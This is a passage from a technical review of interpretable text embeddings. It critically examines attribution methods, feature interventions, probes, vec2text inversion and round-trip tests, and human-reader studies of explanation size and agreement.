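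0.5312 = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a₁₀₂₄x₁₀₂₄

where a is AnglE's vector for the anchor and x its vector for the title. A reader can see how much this anchor adds to the inner product with the antenna title. Why AnglE places the title that close to a paper on students' emotions remains hidden in 1,024 products that nobody can read.

Unlike a black-box dimension, the anchor is still a fixed text that anyone can look up. Readers can point out a value they find absurd, as with the horoscope that ranked third for a patient with lung cancer, and the developer can then replace the anchor.

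LDIR explains why an encoder such as AnglE scored two texts as similar by using a thousand more similarity scores from the same encoder, 500 for each text. Any systematic fault in AnglE carries over to all of them. If AnglE gave a sentence and its negation almost the same vector, their 500 anchor values would nearly match too, and the list of contributions would look coherent. Question-based embeddings also depend on a black-box encoder, but a person can check them by answering the questions independently, which isn't possible for an anchor value such as 0.5312.

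### Tracing a score to pairs of words

Attribution methods divide a similarity score among pairs of words, one from each text, to try to explain how the encoder turns text into an embedding. They use derivatives, which measure how much the embedding changes when the input changes slightly. Attribution is harder with two texts than with one because a word's effect on the score depends on the other text.

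Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, average the derivatives over a path. They start from an uninformative reference input, a row of padding tokens, and move in small steps towards the real text. At each step they compute the encoder's Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every embedding dimension with respect to every input value. The average of these tables is the integrated Jacobian J. For texts a and b with references r and r′, the share of the score that belongs to input values i and j is

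Aᵢⱼ = (a − r)ᵢ · [J(a)ᵀJ(b)]ᵢⱼ · (b − r′)ⱼ

Adding up the entries that belong to the same two tokens gives one number per pair of tokens.

A toy encoder that turns a number x into x² shows why the averaging matters. For the inputs 2 and 3, the score is 4 × 9 = 36. The derivative of x² is 2x, which is 4 at the first input and 6 at the second. Multiplying each input by its derivative, and then multiplying the two results, gives (2 × 4) × (3 × 6) = 144, four times the score. The derivatives averaged along the path from 0 to each input are 2 and 3, and using them instead gives (2 × 2) × (3 × 3) = 36, which equals the score.

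The parts add up to the score only if the reference has a similarity of zero with every text. Ordinary encoders don't satisfy this, so Möller and colleagues subtract the reference's embedding from every embedding. This turns the reference into the zero vector, for which cosine is undefined, so they also switch to the inner product. Both changes alter the scores, and the model needs fine-tuning to recover. Their best adjusted model reached a Spearman correlation of 85.9 on an STS benchmark using cosine similarity, against 87.6 for the ordinary version. But the attributions add up to the inner product, which reached only 82.6. The exact explanation therefore applies to a somewhat worse model than the one a search engine would use. Opitz and colleagues describe an approximate variant that works on unmodified encoders and correlates with the exact one.

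Even for the adjusted model, exactness depends on the number of steps and on the layer. Möller and colleagues can attribute the score to the original input or to the token vectors at any later layer. At layer 9 of their best model, 50 steps left an average error of 0.005. At layer 7 they needed 1,000 steps to reach 0.002, and for the layers nearest the input the error had not begun to settle after 2,500. Accurate attribution therefore takes the fewest steps at the later layers, where each token's vector already contains information from neighbouring tokens. A RoBERTa model of the same depth did better, with an error of 0.01 at the input.

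In one example from Möller and colleagues, the method at layer 9 matches "not" and "good" in one sentence with "bad" in the other, and "coffee" with "coffee". Such matches are appealing, but they rarely contain the whole explanation. The top 5% of token pairs added up to 77% of the score on average, with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points, because large positive and negative parts often cancel. Möller and colleagues had to include at least 78% of the pairs to bring the standard deviation below 5%. For two sentences of 20 tokens each, a reader would need about 312 of the 400 pairs.

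BiLRP, which *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) introduced for images, instead builds its tables by passing each embedding dimension's value back through the network layer by layer. At each layer, it divides the amount arriving at a unit among the units below in proportion to what they contributed. This gives every input token a share of every embedding dimension. For each pair of tokens, one from each text, BiLRP multiplies their shares of each dimension and adds up the products to get the pair's entry in the table.

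Vasileiou and Eberle (2024), in *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, tested BiLRP on a task where they knew the correct explanation. They fine-tuned BERT to predict how many nouns two sentences have in common, so only pairs of identical nouns should matter. The average cosine similarity between the explanation and the true pairs was 0.81 for BiLRP, 0.67 for a direct comparison of token vectors and 0.62 for a method that uses derivatives at the input alone. The model's predictions correlated at 0.89 with the true counts on new sentences, so the model's errors may explain some of the gap between BiLRP's score and a perfect 1.

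Ordinary similarity models have no known answers to check against, so Vasileiou and Eberle also ran a perturbation test. They rebuilt a sentence by adding its tokens in order of relevance and measured how fast its embedding approached that of the full sentence. The embedding approached it faster with BiLRP's order than with a random order or the orders from other methods. This is good evidence that BiLRP finds the important words, but weaker evidence about word pairs, because the test adds tokens to one sentence at a time.

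BiLRP's parts do not add up exactly to the score. Networks add constants, called biases, at many points, and the share of the score that comes from them cannot be assigned to any word. BiLRP also needs considerable computation, since each text requires one backward pass through the network per embedding dimension. AnglE has 1,024 dimensions, so a pair of texts requires 2,048 passes. With LDIR-500, BiLRP could reuse a text's 1,024 passes for every anchor, but the anchors would need 512,000 passes once in advance. A developer could then check whether the word "cancer" links the patient's note to the horoscope.

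Adding up to the score is also a weak guarantee, because assigning the entire score to the first word of each text would satisfy it too. The methods' credibility depends on the rules they use to divide the score. Opitz and colleagues point to a 2024 result that such attributions have fundamental limits even when they come with formal guarantees. Möller and colleagues acknowledge a narrower limit, which is that their method shows which pairs of words mattered for a score but not why.

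### Changing a dimension and checking the result

A more direct test is to remove or alter one dimension and check whether the similarity or the ranking changes as expected from the description. If a dimension stands for antennas, removing it from a query about antennas should lower the rank of papers about antennas and leave other papers roughly where they were.

Researchers have to specify an intervention on an anchor-based embedding carefully. The anchor about named entities contributes the most to the inner product of the two titles, 31% over the four printed dimensions.

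| Intervention on the named-entity anchor | Inner product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Set to zero for the entity title only | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Set to zero for both titles | 0.68 | 0.90 |

Removing the largest positive contribution from both titles increases their cosine similarity, because it also shortens the vectors. This makes sense, since entity recognition is what distinguishes one title from the other, but the list of contributions suggests the opposite. Both results follow from the same numbers, so anyone who reports that an anchor "raised" a similarity needs to specify whether they mean its share of the inner product or the effect of removing it.

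The change in the inner product also follows from arithmetic, so it would occur even if the dimension had no meaning. An intervention tests the description only when someone uses the description to predict which texts will move.

*Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (Shin and Kim, 2026) comes close to this. Shin and Kim used the encoder E5-large-v2 to embed 3.8 million Wikipedia sentences and trained a sparse autoencoder on the embeddings. The autoencoder has 12,288 features, 32 of which are active for any sentence. GPT-4o-mini labelled each feature based on the sentences that activated it most strongly. They then set one feature of a query to zero, rebuilt the query's embedding from the remaining features and repeated the search.

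One query was about updated safety guidelines for heavy machinery operators. When Shin and Kim set the feature "Industrial Safety" to zero, the top-ranked sentence fell to ninth, and sentences about changes to rules and permits moved up. For another query, about breaking the long-jump record at Olympic trials, the top five results all mentioned jumps. After Shin and Kim removed the feature "Jumping Activities", four of the top five were about other sports.

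The fifth, a sentence about Mike Powell, the long-jump record holder, stayed in fourth place. Its cosine with the query rose from 0.8445 to 0.8495 even though the query had supposedly lost its jumping component. The cosines rose at all five ranks. Rebuilding a query from 32 features changes it even when none are removed, and this may account for part of the new ranking. A search with the rebuilt but unedited query would have separated the effect of rebuilding from the effect of the deletion. Removing a random active feature of similar strength would have shown how much any deletion reorders the results.

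Shin and Kim present four chosen queries, which show that the method can work but are too few to measure how often it does. They also list a feature for "Ajax" that responds to the football club, a ship and the Greek hero. A user who removed it to get rid of football would also lose the ship and the hero.

*iBERT* reports a similar but larger test. Its encoder has eight sense vectors per token, and the researchers matched each sense to the writing styles that activated it most. They then removed one sense at a time from texts in a given style, such as sarcasm, and measured the cosine distance to the average embedding of the opposite style. If the sense carries the style, removing it should shrink that distance and leave the distances to unrelated styles about the same.

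| Styles matched to the sense | Distance to the opposite style | Distance to other styles | Reported reduction for other styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case, misspellings | 1.333 → 0.469 | 0.414 → 0.324 | −4.3% |
| Humour, sarcasm, metaphor, offensiveness | 0.563 → 0.310 | 0.412 → 0.299 | −2.2% |
| Passive voice, contractions | 0.326 → 0.237 | 0.452 → 0.271 | 8.7% |
| Determiners, certainty | 0.353 → 0.328 | 0.488 → 0.347 | −2.6% |

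Across the eight senses, the reported reductions in distance to the matched style range from 7% to 66%. The researchers conclude that removing a sense has little effect on other styles, for which they report average changes between −10.7% and 15.2%. But in the same table, the average distances to other styles fall by 22% to 41%. Both sets of figures can be right if the percentages are averages over individual styles, because a few small distances that grow by a large percentage can offset many that shrink. Still, for three of the eight senses, the average distance to other styles fell by a larger share than the distance to the matched one. Removing the sense for misspellings strongly affects the intended style, but the evidence that such edits leave everything else unchanged is less convincing.

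Park and colleagues tested explanations of retrieval scores by simulation instead of intervention. They showed people a query, two passages and descriptions of the sparse features active in each, weighted to favour rare features. They then asked which passage the search encoder SimLM had ranked higher.

| Passages compared | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Two relevant passages, both in the top 1,000 | 90.3% |
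| A relevant passage in the top 1,000 and a relevant one below it | 93.8% |
| An irrelevant passage in the top 1,000 and a relevant one below it | 92.1% |

Guessing would give 50%. In the first two comparisons, some people may have answered correctly by judging which passage fitted the query better. The last comparison is more informative because the encoder made a mistake there, so a reader who went by relevance would pick the wrong passage. The feature descriptions presumably helped people choose. However, "irrelevant" in this dataset only means "not the official answer", so some of those passages may have suited the query well.

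Simulation and intervention can give different results. The descriptions might help predict the ranking because they summarise the passages well, even if SimLM's score doesn't depend on the features they describe. Deleting those features and repeating the search would test whether the score depends on them.

### What an embedding holds and what its similarity uses

A dimension can hold information that hardly affects any similarity score. In a two-dimensional embedding of news stories, for example, the first dimension might encode topic and the second location, with much smaller values in the second.

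| Story | Topic | Location |
|---|---|---|
| Business in Japan | 1 | 0.1 |
| Business in Brazil | 1 | −0.1 |
| Sport in Japan | −1 | 0.1 |

The two business stories have a cosine of 0.98, and the two stories from Japan have a cosine of −0.98. The sign of the second number identifies each story's location perfectly, so describing that dimension as "location" would pass a test of whether the description predicts the dimension's values. But deleting the dimension would change the cosines only to 1 and −1, so location explains almost nothing about the similarity scores.

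Researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from the vector, to measure what information an embedding contains. A linear probe can give a large weight to any direction, including one that barely affects the cosine similarity. A successful probe therefore shows that the information is present, but not whether the similarity depends on it.

Luo and Chatziafratis (2026), in *Lend Me Your Eyes*, found this gap in real encoders. They embedded 2,144 New York Times articles labeled by topic and country. A probe could predict the country from every encoder's embeddings with 94% to 96% accuracy, but the embeddings did not cluster by country.

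Luo and Chatziafratis then changed what the similarity between embeddings depends on, without retraining the encoder. They gave a language model each article followed by a question, such as where the story takes place, and recorded how much attention the model paid to each word just before answering. An encoder usually averages its token vectors or lets one token collect information from the others. In both cases, they multiplied the encoder's own token weights by the language model's, so that place names counted for more. The V-measure for clustering by country rose by 15 to 27 points, while the accuracy of the probe changed by less than one point, because the embeddings already contained the location before the reweighting.

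In the toy example, multiplying the second column by 20 has the same effect. The scaling adds no information, but it changes the cosine between the two stories from Japan to 0.6 and the cosine between the two business stories to −0.6.

The results differed for single sentences labelled by the type of one named entity, where the new weights also raised the probe's accuracy, by 3 to 11 points. Averaging over the whole sentence had diluted information about the entity's type so much that the probe could not fully recover it.

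The dimensions of an interpretable embedding may accurately record a text's location, tone and subject even if the cosine similarity between embeddings depends almost entirely on subject.

### Turning the vector back into text

Researchers can also test whether an explanation of the whole vector is faithful. In a round-trip test, a decoder turns the vector into text, the original encoder embeds that text, and the researchers compare the two vectors. A cosine similarity close to 1 suggests that the text captures what the vector encodes.

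The best-known decoder, vec2text, comes from research on privacy. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) tested whether someone who stole a database of embeddings could recover the documents. Vec2text trains one model to guess a text from its embedding and another to correct the guess. The corrector receives the target embedding, the guess, the guess's embedding and the difference between the two embeddings. It writes a new guess, which is then embedded and corrected in the same way. In the strongest setting, vec2text runs for 50 rounds and continues each round with the several candidates whose embeddings are closest to the target.

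| Encoder | Average length | Attempt | Texts recovered exactly | Cosine with the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | 32 tokens | First guess | 0% | 0.91 |
| GTR-base | 32 tokens | After 50 rounds | 92.0% | 0.99 |
| OpenAI's ada-002 | 32 tokens | After 50 rounds | 60.9% | 0.99 |
| OpenAI's ada-002 | 81 tokens | First guess | 0.6% | 0.95 |
| OpenAI's ada-002 | 81 tokens | After 50 rounds | 8.0% | 0.99 |

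The recovery of short texts shows that a dense embedding can hold nearly everything in a sentence. But cosine similarity is a poor measure of how well a text has been recovered. It is 0.99 both when 92% of the texts are exactly right and when only 8% are. Even the first guesses for the longer texts reach 0.95, so a researcher needs the typical cosine between unrelated texts to interpret such a figure. In one clinical note, vec2text changed the surname Arntson to Arpson, an error that would matter a great deal to the patient, even though the average cosine for those notes was 0.98.

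Later work made such attacks easier to apply. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) presents a method that recovers the main content of a text without a separate decoder for each encoder. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained vec2text on newer commercial encoders and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters. With only five rounds of correction on embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, it exactly recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones. The health-related instructions may be easier to recover because many follow a pattern such as "What are the symptoms of…".

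A decoder can also write a description instead of trying to recover the original text. In *Demystifying Embedding Spaces using Large Language Models*, Tennenholtz, Chow and colleagues (2023) trained a language model to write about a film from an embedding of plot descriptions and reviews, without being given the film's title. They then embedded the model's text, compared that embedding with the original one, and asked 100 people to rate the text.

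| Task | Cosine after the round trip | Quality rated by people (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Pitching the film | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Writing a neutral review | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| Listing similarities | 0.86 | 0.38 |
| Explaining what it has in common with similar films | 0.77 | 0.93 |

The task with the lowest cosine got one of the highest ratings, and the task with the lowest rating still had a cosine of 0.86. Part of this mismatch is expected, since a text that compares several films should not have the same embedding as a text about one. But the mismatch confirms that the round trip does not measure whether people find the output good.

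The strongest argument against relying on round trips comes from a debate about language models. A natural language autoencoder consists of one model that describes a language model's internal vector in English and another that rebuilds the vector from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that accurate reconstruction shows only that a description is sufficient to identify the vector. They imagine a description that mentions words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the words alone are enough to identify the vector, the claim about softening could be false without making the reconstruction less accurate.

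They also cite an experiment in which the method's developers deleted individual claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. The trends were noisy, but deleting true claims did the most harm, which suggests that truth helps on average. Deleting false claims related to the subject did more harm than deleting unrelated false ones, so a false claim can apparently help if it points to roughly the right region.

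In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that better reconstruction did not always make descriptions more useful. They tested, among other things, whether the descriptions revealed when a passage of prose was written or which technique a mathematical answer used. Both scores improved over the first 100 of 500 training rounds and then declined, while reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that training replaced useful information with details that helped more to rebuild the vector. They also point out that the objective has degenerate solutions, such as repeating the original context word for word.

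These studies concern the internal vectors of language models, but the problem is at least as clear for text embeddings. Vec2text tries to reproduce the original text word for word. Someone who wants to know why a search engine matched two contracts already has both, and a perfect copy would not show which clauses produced the score.

A good round trip doesn't make the dimensions readable either. If someone rotated every vector in the same way, a decoder that first undid the rotation would recover the same texts, so the test gives the same result on the original axes as on arbitrary ones. An embedding can also have readable dimensions and fail the test. The 213 general questions at the top level of Oda and colleagues' hierarchy are easy enough to understand, but many different texts get the same answers, and no decoder could tell which of those texts a vector came from.

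## Testing with human readers

To find out whether people can use an explanation, a researcher has to give it to them and record how long they take and what they get right. Researchers have run such experiments on graphs and lists of rules, and the cognitive load measure comes from one of them. Work on question-based and anchor-based embeddings has relied mostly on counts and worked examples.

### What COGAM counted

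Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020), in *COGAM*, set out to simplify generalised additive models. These statistical models predict an outcome, such as the price of a house, by adding up one curve for each input, so the explanation is a grid of line graphs. COGAM smooths some of the curves, replaces others with bars and drops the least useful inputs.

To decide how far to simplify, they needed a number for reading effort. Earlier research had found that people take longer to understand a line whose trend reverses. They therefore split each curve at its peaks and troughs and called the pieces "visual chunks", so a curve with three turning points has four. The load of a whole display is proportional to

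N + αL + βB

where N is the number of chunks in the curved graphs, L the number of straight-line graphs and B the number of bars. The weights α and β allow for differences in how long each kind of item takes to read.

These weights were estimated from the reading times of 305 people. Each person studied one of 27 displays, with 4, 8 or 12 inputs, and knew they would have to answer questions about it from memory. A straight-line graph had 1.83 times the weight of one chunk of a curve. The fitted equation, which also included each person's age and accuracy of recall, explained 34% of the variation in the logarithm of reading time.

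The evidence for the chunk as a unit is weaker than the formula suggests. Each curved graph added 0.385 to the logarithm of reading time, but each chunk subtracted 0.073 when the number of graphs stayed the same. Chunks got a positive weight only because the displays had about 0.293 curved graphs per chunk, and 0.293 × 0.385 − 0.073 is about 0.04. The experiment therefore shows that reading time increases with the number of curved graphs, but not with how wiggly each graph is. *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues, 2024) examines how features such as the number of peaks and troughs relate to the load that people perceive.

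In the main experiment, 398 people each studied one of three explanations of house prices: bars only, COGAM's mixture of bars and curves, or the full set of curves. People read the bars and the mixture faster than the full curves and redrew them more accurately from memory. Ratings of mental effort averaged 5.77 out of 7 and did not differ significantly between the three groups, perhaps because all three displays were hard to memorise.

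The participants then got their display back and worked out how much the price would change if one input changed. This time people with the full curves gave the most accurate answers and people with only bars the least accurate. One participant who had the mixture complained that the multipliers left the reader to do much of the maths. The result shows that an explanation can be quick to read but hard to use. Having fewer items may not be what made the answers worse, though, because the bars also differed from the curves in form and came from a less accurate model.

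Only about one in five people who started the survey passed its graph-reading test, so these results describe people who are fairly skilled at reading graphs.

### From chunks to questions

Sun and colleagues count questions instead of visual chunks, so COGAM's reading times do not apply to their measure. COGAM's fitted equation predicts the logarithm of reading time, which means each additional chunk multiplies the reading time. At 0.039 per chunk, and assuming natural logarithms, CQG-MBQA's average load of 449 would multiply it by about 40 million. The equation was fitted to displays with at most 12 inputs and can't be extrapolated that far.

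Abdul and colleagues left text to future work. They suggest dividing it into chunks by sentence or by meaning, and controlling for people's verbal ability and memory. The same method would suit embeddings. Readers would study explanations with different numbers of questions and anchors. A regression on their reading times would then give the effort an anchor takes relative to a question, just as α gives the effort a straight line takes relative to a chunk.

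That ratio could change how the published loads compare. Binarised LDIR-500 has a load of 14, and the 1,000-question version of CQG-MBQA has an estimated load of 43 at about the same STS quality. If an anchor took three times as long to read as a question, the two explanations would take about the same time to read. Questions in the example from Sun and colleagues average ten words, while the anchors that worked well in LDIR could have up to 100 tokens, so a ratio of three or more is quite possible.

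### Size, time and accuracy

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, varied the size of an explanation more systematically. Their participants read invented rules about which foods or medicines suited various aliens, a subject nobody knew about beforehand. A rule might be that an alien who is calm, or who is nodding when it is sunny, wants certain groups of food. The researchers recruited 150 people for each of six experiments and kept the 52 to 70 in each who passed the practice questions and stayed attentive.

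Each participant did three tasks. In the simulation task, they predicted the system's recommendation from the rules and some facts about the alien. In the verification task, they checked whether a given recommendation fitted the rules. In the counterfactual task, they decided whether changing one fact would change the answer.

Readers took more time with longer explanations, but how much more depended heavily on what was added. Each extra line of rules added about one second, while each new concept, meaning a combination of conditions that recurs in the rules, added about six. Repeating the same condition in more lines had no significant effect. The text and the results table are inconsistent on whether the effect of length was significant for both foods and medicines, but the estimates for the two are similar.

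Giving a concept a name and a separate definition, instead of spelling it out inside a longer line, also slowed people down by 8 seconds for foods and 13 for medicines. Lage and colleagues suggest that the extra definitions may have made the rules harder to scan. Oda and colleagues replace specific questions with general ones that have no definitions to look up, so these may not slow readers in the same way. Still, a shorter list of more abstract items isn't necessarily faster to read.

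None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, and they think any difficulty therefore showed up as slower responses rather than more errors. Participants also rated the explanations that took longer as harder to use, though the researchers warn that this may be partly because paid online workers earn more per hour when they finish quickly.

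Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether better understanding leads to better decisions. They showed 3,800 people functionally identical models that differed in the number of inputs and in whether people could see how the model worked. People predicted the model's output best when it had few inputs and they could see how it worked. But this did not make them more likely to follow its predictions when doing so would have helped them. Seeing how the model worked also made people worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to process.

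| Outcome | Finding | Does it support using a count? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or response time | Shorter with smaller explanations (Abdul and colleagues; Lage and colleagues) | Yes |
| Predicting the model's output | Best with a visible model and few inputs (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues) | Yes |
| Rated effort | Lower with smaller explanations in one study (Lage and colleagues), no significant difference in another (Abdul and colleagues) | Partly |
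| Answering correctly | No significant effect of size (Lage and colleagues) | No |
| Working out the effect of a change | Worst with the simplest display (Abdul and colleagues) | No |
| Following the model when that helps | No improvement (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues) | No |

The number of items is therefore a reasonable proxy for reading time when the items are of the same kind, but a poor proxy for how well people understand them. The table omits the result on mistakes because that result concerns visibility, not the number of inputs. The result still matters for embeddings, since a lawyer or doctor who looks at the dimensions behind a match may be checking whether the match is wrong.

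### Evidence in the embedding papers

The papers on interpretable text embeddings offer other kinds of evidence.

| Embedding | Evidence that it is interpretable |
|---|---|
| CQG-MBQA | Cognitive load, and nine questions about one pair of medical titles |
| LDIR | Cognitive load after binarisation, a rating of "medium" by its own developers, and four anchors for two titles |
| QIME | The three highest-scoring questions for one patient |
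| Hierarchical questions | Cognitive load, a model's estimates of whether specific questions entail general ones, and one query with its passage |

Worked examples show what an explanation looks like, but the developers choose them and already know what the answer should be. Wang and colleagues call human evaluation crucial but leave it for later. Oda and colleagues ask for a more comprehensive human evaluation of their questions, having inspected only samples because there were too many to check by hand. Anchors are easier to inspect in full. Even at 100 tokens each, LDIR's 500 anchors would total 50,000 tokens, which one person could read in a few hours.

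Tang and colleagues add that biomedical researchers, clinicians and policy analysts may need different things from an interpretable embedding, and they leave tests in real clinical work to future research. A single average over all readers could hide such differences. If clinicians predicted a medical embedding's behaviour well and policy analysts did no better than chance, the average would look like moderate success for everyone. It would be better to recruit and report on each group separately. Recruiting specialists is feasible, since Herm (2023) measured the cognitive load, task performance and task time of 271 prospective physicians in *Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load*.

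Park and colleagues ran a similar test, in which people predicted a search encoder's rankings. But it used descriptions of sparse features, so it does not show how well people read anchors or yes/no questions.

### Whether readers agree

The main dispute over the two designs is whether different readers would interpret the embeddings the same way. Oda and colleagues write that because methods such as LDIR produce dense vectors, "their interpretations may vary across individuals". They think this is less likely with question-based embeddings because those are sparse. They do not test this claim, and Wang and colleagues do not test the opposite one.

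The claim is plausible, since a reader can't tell from a similarity of 0.53 alone whether it is high. But LDIR differs from CQG-MBQA in several ways. Its values are graded, nearly all of them are non-zero, and its dimensions refer to texts instead of questions. If people agreed less about LDIR, a direct comparison would not show which difference was responsible.

A better test would show the same anchors in three formats. One group of readers would see the dense values, and a second would see each value as low, medium or high compared with a large collection of texts. A third would see only whether each value passes a threshold. A fourth group could read a question-based embedding of the same texts, which would show what replacing anchors with questions adds.

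Readers in every group would answer the same question about each text, such as whether it is about medicine, without seeing the text. The question would stay the same because people agree more often by chance when they have fewer answers to choose from. Asking readers to state a printed value would not be useful, because everyone can read a number such as 1.

Raw agreement can mislead, so the researcher should correct it for chance. Cohen's kappa does this for two readers:

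κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of texts on which the two readers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each gave the same number of yes answers but assigned them to texts at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The table uses invented data for two readers and 20 texts. In each row, both readers give the same number of yes answers.

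| Format (invented data) | Both say yes | Both say no | They differ | Raw agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense values | 7 | 7 | 6 | 70% | 50% | 0.40 |
| Low, medium or high | 8 | 8 | 4 | 80% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Yes or no | 1 | 15 | 4 | 80% | 74.5% | 0.22 |

In the last row, each reader says yes to 3 texts out of 20. Two people who said yes that rarely would agree on 0.15² + 0.85² = 74.5% of the texts without looking at the vectors, so in this example yes/no values have higher raw agreement than dense values but a lower kappa. This could easily happen in a real study, because most values in a question-based embedding are 0 and readers who see few 1s may answer no by default. Choosing texts so that about half of them are about medicine would reduce the problem.

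Twenty texts would be far too few in practice, because agreement on just one more text would have raised the kappa of the two readers of dense values from 0.40 to about 0.50. A real study would also need more than two readers, and the researcher could then average kappa over all pairs of readers.

Readers can also agree on a wrong answer. If several people saw only that a horoscope was among the top anchors for a text about a patient with lung cancer, they might all conclude that the text was about astrology. The researcher should therefore have other people read the texts and answer the same question, then report how often the vector readers' answers matched theirs. If readers agreed as often and were as accurate with low, medium and high labels as with yes/no answers, the ambiguity would come from how LDIR displays its values, which its developers could fix without changing the embedding.

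### Predicting which pair scores higher

Agreement about single texts does not show whether people understand similarity scores. The simulation task of Lage and colleagues is a useful model for testing this. A reader would see two pairs of texts, with each text represented only by the descriptions and values of its five highest dimensions, and predict which pair has the higher similarity score. Random guessing would be right half the time.

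As in description scoring, the control uses the wrong descriptions. The researcher shuffles them so that each anchor's description goes to a different dimension, and uses the same shuffled assignment for every text. Two texts with high values on dimension 12 still share a description, but it is the wrong one. Readers may therefore still do better than chance by comparing the numbers or counting the shared dimensions, but the meanings of the descriptions no longer help them.

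Shuffling the descriptions separately for each text would make the control too easy to beat. Besides assigning the wrong meanings, it would usually give a shared dimension different descriptions in different texts. Even readers who ignored the meanings and only counted matching descriptions would then do better with the real ones.

Suppose readers were right 80% of the time with the real descriptions and 65% with the shuffled ones. With 200 answers in each condition, the standard error of the 15-point difference would be about 4.4 points, so the difference would probably not be due to chance. With 40 answers in each, the standard error would be nearly 10 points and the result would be inconclusive. These figures treat all answers as independent, but answers from the same reader tend to be similar, so a real study would need more answers.

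The choice of pairs also matters, because almost any explanation would pass the test if one pair were nearly identical and the other unrelated. The most informative cases, as in the experiment by Park and colleagues, are those where the embedding ranks the pairs differently than people do. These cases could also show whether the explanation helps readers notice the embedding's mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people had more trouble noticing a model's mistakes when they could see inside it.

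Prediction may be the easiest of the tasks. In experiments by Lage and colleagues, people were significantly less accurate on counterfactual questions than on simulation, and usually slower. A study of embeddings could add a counterfactual task that asks readers whether a stated change to one text, such as deleting its only mention of a drug, would raise or lower the score. Readers who could predict rankings but not the effect of such a change would have only a limited understanding of the score.

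### Existing human explanations

Researchers can reuse some existing human data. Opitz and colleagues describe the interpretable STS dataset, which Lopez-Gazpio and colleagues released in 2017. For this dataset, people compared individual segments of two texts as well as the whole texts. Given "A man plays the guitar" and "A man plays the flute", an annotator might mark the first segments as equivalent and the instruments as related but different.

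This fits methods that match words or attribute the score to them. A researcher could add up the attributions within each pair of segments and check whether the largest totals fall on the segments that people linked. It is less suited to LDIR, because an anchor's contribution belongs to the whole text rather than to any position in it. Opitz and colleagues consider a second dataset, C-STS, closer to embeddings whose features have stated meanings. In C-STS, people rate how similar two texts are in one specified respect, so the ratings could test a dimension or block meant to capture that respect.

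Both datasets record how people see the similarity, which may differ from how the encoder computes it. Opitz and colleagues cite a study of a third dataset, STS3k, which found that leading models matched the pattern of human similarity judgements poorly. If an encoder ignores a negation that people consider decisive, a faithful explanation of its score has to differ from the human one, and close agreement between them would be evidence against the explanation method.
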